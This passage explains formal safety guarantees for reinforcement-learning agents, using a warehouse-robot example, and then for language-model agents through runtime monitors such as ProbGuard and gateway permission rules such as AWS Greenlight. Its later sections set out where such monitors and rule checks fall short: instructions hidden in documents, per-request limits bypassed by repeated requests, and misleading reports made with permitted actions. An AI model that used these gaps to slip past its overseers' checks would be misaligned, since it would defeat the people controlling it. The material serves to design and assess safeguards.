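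A designer can also combine shielding with model checking. A shield that checks each action separately does not limit the total risk, but after training, a model checker can calculate that risk by treating the agent and its shield as a single policy. If the risk is above the threshold, the designer can make the shield stricter and check again.

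## What a guarantee covers and what it assumes

A proof about a reinforcement-learning agent shows that a bound follows from certain premises. It cannot show that the premises are true of a real warehouse. For the warehouse robot with a budget shield and a threshold of 0.05, the complete guarantee is a conditional statement. If

1. the model's states record everything that affects what happens next,
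2. the list of unsafe states contains every outcome the designer wants to avoid,
3. the true transition probabilities always lie within the shield's sets,
4. the robot can do only what the model's actions describe,
5. the shield always knows the current state, and
6. the software calculates correctly,

then the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe state is at most 0.05, whatever its learning algorithm does. When the sets come from samples, the third premise holds only with the stated confidence.

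### What the model leaves out

Suppose the aisle floor is wet a tenth of the time, and crossing causes a crash with probability 0.55 when it is wet and 0.05 when it is dry. An engineer who tests at random times measures the average, 0.1, and leaves the wetness out of the model. But the agent has a camera and learns that a wet aisle has no people in it, so crossing is quicker. It shuttles between dock and aisle with its full budget until the floor is wet, then crosses with probability 0.5, as the shield allows. Its risk is 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275, more than five times the threshold.

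The designer can add wetness to the state, but each yes-or-no feature can double the number of states, so ten features can multiply it by 1,024. Robust shielding avoids this growth by accounting for any crash probability from 0.05 to 0.55. The robot may then cross with probability at most 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, and its average chance of reaching the goal falls from 0.45 to about 0.08.

A mistake in the list of unsafe states is harder to notice, because every calculation is still correct. No algorithm can add a harm that nobody thought of, and Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a shield gives no protection against a state that the model wrongly labels as harmless. A shield can keep a drone out of states marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A cautious designer can mark doubtful states as unsafe too, such as every state within a metre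 of a person, but this leaves the agent fewer actions and perhaps no policy that meets the threshold.

### Small errors over unlimited time

Suppose the model gives shuttling between dock and aisle no risk at all, but each step really has a 0.001 chance of causing a crash. The dock and aisle are then not an end component, and the proof that the robot can stay there safely forever is worthless, because it will eventually crash with probability one. A much smaller error has the same eventual effect:

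| Unmodelled crash chance per step | First step at which risk exceeds 0.05 | Risk after 1,000 steps | Risk with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 51,294 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 513 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 52 | 0.632 | 1 |

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), applied the same arithmetic to software agents in December 2026. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* that Garman put the success rate after 1,000 loops, each with a 0.1% error rate, at about 35%. The figure is closer to 37% if errors are independent and a single error ruins the task.

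A time limit bounds how much errors in the model can affect the estimated risk. If the model's probability for any event in a single step is off by at most e, its estimate of the risk over H steps is off by at most H × e. For e = 0.001 and 50 steps, this is 0.05. Renewing a 50-step guarantee does not extend it to longer runs, because a risk of 0.05 in each of 20 periods gives a 0.64 probability of at least one safety violation.

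A designer who needs a guarantee for unlimited time can give the robot somewhere it can stay indefinitely, for example by letting it switch off at the dock. This creates a new end component. Its safety depends on the fact that a robot without power does not move, which is easier to establish than a crash probability of exactly zero on every trip.

### Several candidate environments

A robust MDP lets the probabilities change at every step. Sometimes an engineer knows more than that, for example that the robot is in one of three warehouses and will stay there. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*. A multiple-environment MDP is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions but possibly different transitions. The agent does not know which one it is in, and a policy's value is its probability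 of success in the worst of them.

Because the environment stays the same, the agent can learn about it. In one example, someone removes a card from a pack of 52 and the agent has to name it. The agent may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes, but it has only one guess. If it waits until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, it wins with probability one. In a second version, someone adds a duplicate card instead. The agent can draw many times and name the card it has seen most often. More draws can bring its chance of winning arbitrarily close to one, but never to one. In a robust MDP, the missing card could change at every step, so every guess could be wrong.

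The agent may also need to choose at random. Suppose one of two doors leads to the goal and the other to a crash, and the doors are swapped between the two candidate environments. Always choosing the same door fails in one environment, while tossing a coin succeeds with probability 1/2 in both.

Finding these policies can take a lot of computation. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether policies can bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to one in all environments at once. A polynomial-time algorithm is therefore unlikely, although one exists for any fixed number of environments. Their algorithm for approximating other values may need doubly exponential memory. The guarantee does not apply if the real warehouse is not one of the listed environments.

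### Interference with the agent's actions

Actuators fail, wind moves drones and people push robots. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) models such interference as disturbances, each of which replaces the agent's action with another from a given list. A policy's breaking point is the smallest number of disturbances that makes it miss its specification. The paper counts disturbances rather than treating them as chance events, because their probabilities are hard to estimate and an average can hide how easily a policy fails. Assuming an opponent who may interfere at every step is usually too pessimistic.

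Suppose the robot's policy is to always go back, but a disturbance makes it cross, and its risk must stay below 0.05. One disturbance raises the risk to 0.1, so the worst-case breaking point is 1. An opponent who disturbs the robot with probability 0.5 raises the risk to exactly 0.05, so the expected breaking point is 0.5. If the risk only has to stay below 0.2, no number of disturbances can break the policy, because the robot crosses at most once.

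Some policies break only if the disturbances go on forever. Suppose the robot crosses at the first opportunity and is required to reach the goal with probability above 0.8. Each disturbance sends it back to the dock. After any finite number of disturbances, the robot still crosses and reaches the goal with probability 0.9. To break the policy, the opponent must keep the robot in the end component of dock and aisle. This takes a disturbance on every second step, so the worst-case breaking point is a frequency of 1/2. Holding the robot there in one run out of nine is enough to lower its probability of success to 0.8, so the breaking point in expected frequency is 1/18.

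For a given memoryless policy, Grover and colleagues compute the expected breaking point in polynomial time. Their worst-case algorithm uses polynomial memory but may take exponential time. The policy with the highest worst-case breaking point may have to count the disturbances so far. They report no experiments. The model also specifies which disturbances are possible, so an unlisted one can still break the policy.

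### Hidden states and faulty software

A shield that mistakes the current state can permit the wrong action. Suppose the robot crashes with probability 0.02 when it crosses an empty aisle and 0.5 when a cart is coming, and a shelf hides the cart from the camera. The usual model for this is a partially observable MDP, in which several states can produce the same observation. Koenighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for such models is hard and sometimes impossible for any algorithm. A conservative shield can still be feasible if it permits only what is safe in every state the robot might be in. With a crash budget of 0.05, the robot could always cross an aisle known to be empty, but when a cart might be coming, this shield lets it cross with probability at most 0.1.

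Certificates and verified model checkers leave much less software to trust, but they require longer running times or laborious proofs. Proofs can also cover the systems around the agent. AWS reports that its developers used a formal specification to find a bug in its storage service S3 and prove that no others of its type remained. S3 has more than 300 microservices, too many for developers to think through every combination of rare events. Ordinary tests give weaker evidence. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) turns test suites into verification tasks, which catch faulty programs that the tests alone would miss.

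### Safety by doing nothing

With a threshold of zero, the warehouse robot never crosses and never reaches the goal, but it still meets its specification. A robot that switches itself off at the dock meets it too. A safety specification doesn't require the robot to be useful, so the designer has to require that separately.

Suppose the robot must reach the goal with probability at least g and keep its risk at or below δ. If it crosses with probability x, it needs 0.9x ≥ g and 0.1x ≤ δ. For any δ up to 0.1, this is possible exactly when g ≤ 9δ. With a risk limit of 0.05, the robot has at most a 45% chance of success, and with a limit of zero it cannot succeed at all. A model checker can detect that the two requirements conflict before anyone builds the robot. The designer then has to accept more risk, expect less success or make the aisle safer.

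Shields are less suited to enforcing goals. As Koenighofer and colleagues explain, no finite part of a run can violate the requirement that a drone eventually reaches its destination. A shield can only keep the drone out of states from which the destination is unreachable, for instance by stopping it from draining its battery. Even if crossing were perfectly safe, such a shield would let the warehouse robot shuttle forever, because the goal would always be reachable.

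One remedy is to assume that the agent sometimes explores at random, so that it eventually crosses with probability one. But in the original warehouse, this would raise the risk to 0.1, twice the permitted level.

### Predicting a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or running a command. If its environment is a small MDP, a model checker can query the language model in every state, as it does with any other memoryless policy. But most of these agents work with documents, websites and people, for which nobody has an MDP.

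Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, instead learn a Markov chain that describes the agent and its surroundings together:

1. Experts choose yes-or-no features that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen. They also decide which combinations are unsafe.
2. The program records runs of the agent and counts how often one combination follows another. In one example, an agent in the kitchen turned the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, which gives a probability of about 0.17.
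3. The program adds a small constant to the count of every transition that could really happen, so that none has probability zero merely because it is missing from the records.
4. While the agent works, the monitor calculates the probability of staying safe from the current combination. If this falls below a threshold, it prompts the agent again or stops it.

In household tasks, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but it completed fewer tasks. In driving scenarios, the monitor gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms.

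These are good results for a monitor, but they do not bound the risk. About a third of the unsafe behaviour remained after prompting. Wang and colleagues analyse how far sampling error can distort the chain, but a Markov chain also assumes that the future depends only on the current combination of features. A language model chooses its actions based on the whole conversation, so two agents in the same kitchen with the same stove may be about to do very different things. The counts also come from past runs, so they may be a poor guide once a developer updates the language model or an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent reads.

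### Proving properties of permission rules

Several companies now sell or give away tools that use rules about what an agent may ask other software to do, without predicting the agent's behavior. VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* gives the example of a customer-service agent that may grant refunds of up to $100 and must pass larger claims to a human. A gateway outside the agent checks each request, so the same limits apply even if an attacker misleads the agent into making different requests.

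This resembles a classical shield with the agent itself as the opponent. The rules have to hold whatever the agent requests, so the proof needs no probabilities or model of the agent's behavior. According to AWS, this works at scale only if reasoning about the rules is easier than reasoning about the agent.

The newest example is AWS Greenlight, released as a preview in December 2026. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, it blocks all tools and network destinations by default. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents and logs, and automated reasoning finds conflicting rules and paths by which the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. The company's staff then approve the rules.

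Other companies offer related tools. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a framework that uses the theorem prover Z3 to check policies, including those that AI agents write. NVIDIA has a prover for the policies of OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. According to *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)* (zredlined, 2026), it should determine whether data can leave the sandbox and whether an agent that should only read can also write.

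Checking each request separately has the same weakness as checking each action's risk separately. If a rule caps each refund at $100, an agent can still grant 50 refunds, totaling $5,000, without breaking it. The designer needs a rule that limits the running total, much as a shield needs a risk budget. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says that Greenlight's rules can depend on earlier events in a task and that its solver searches all sequences of tool calls for a violation.

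The guarantee still depends on its premises. Dickson points out that the analysis assumes that each tool's output is correct, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". The proof covers the gateway that the user names, but does not establish that the agent has no access to another. A proof can also show that a set of rules is consistent without showing that the rules are right. In the robot example, the equivalent problems would be a shield that has the wrong state, a robot that has an extra action, and an incomplete list of unsafe states. Rules that block every request would pass any safety check, but the agent would do nothing.

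### The case for proof and the doubt about world models

Supporters of formal methods argue that tests cannot cover enough of a system's possible behaviour. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, Leonardo de Moura of AWS says that exhaustively testing a complex distributed protocol could take longer than the lifetime of the sun, while a proof tool can often settle a question in seconds. Byron Cook, also of AWS, worries most about agents that seem to work but have permission to do something nobody intended, because the company may discover this only after an irreversible action. By attempting a proof, engineers can find such a problem before deployment. A proof also makes the premises explicit, so engineers know what to measure, inspect and monitor.

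A model also only has to include what matters for safety. A model used to check a payment rule, for example, has to include the amount and the recipient, but not the agent's reasons for paying.

It is doubtful whether anyone can build such a model for an agent with open-ended tasks. Koenighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions of states but expect real applications to need far more, and they require a problem that is well understood and can be stated precisely. A message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms, and any of them might change what a language-model agent does next. An abstraction that ignores the wording has to allow for every possible reaction. This is why permission rules, which require no assumptions about the agent, are better developed than predictions of its behaviour.

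Writing the specification is just as difficult. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* describes a process in which software translates a staff handbook or a city's zoning laws into variables and rules, and users then run test cases and refine the result. People therefore still rely on tests to decide whether the rules mean what the handbook means. Some instructions, such as using good judgement with upset customers, have no obvious translation.

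If an agent can read a mailbox and send email, a prover can establish that private data could leave through an outgoing message. But the rules may not capture whether a particular message reveals a secret, because that depends on its meaning. Blocking all outgoing mail would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer answer anyone. Proof is therefore most useful for language-model agents when the harm is visible in the request itself, such as a payment above a limit or the deletion of a protected file. It offers much less protection against bad advice or a misleading report, which an agent can produce using only permitted actions.
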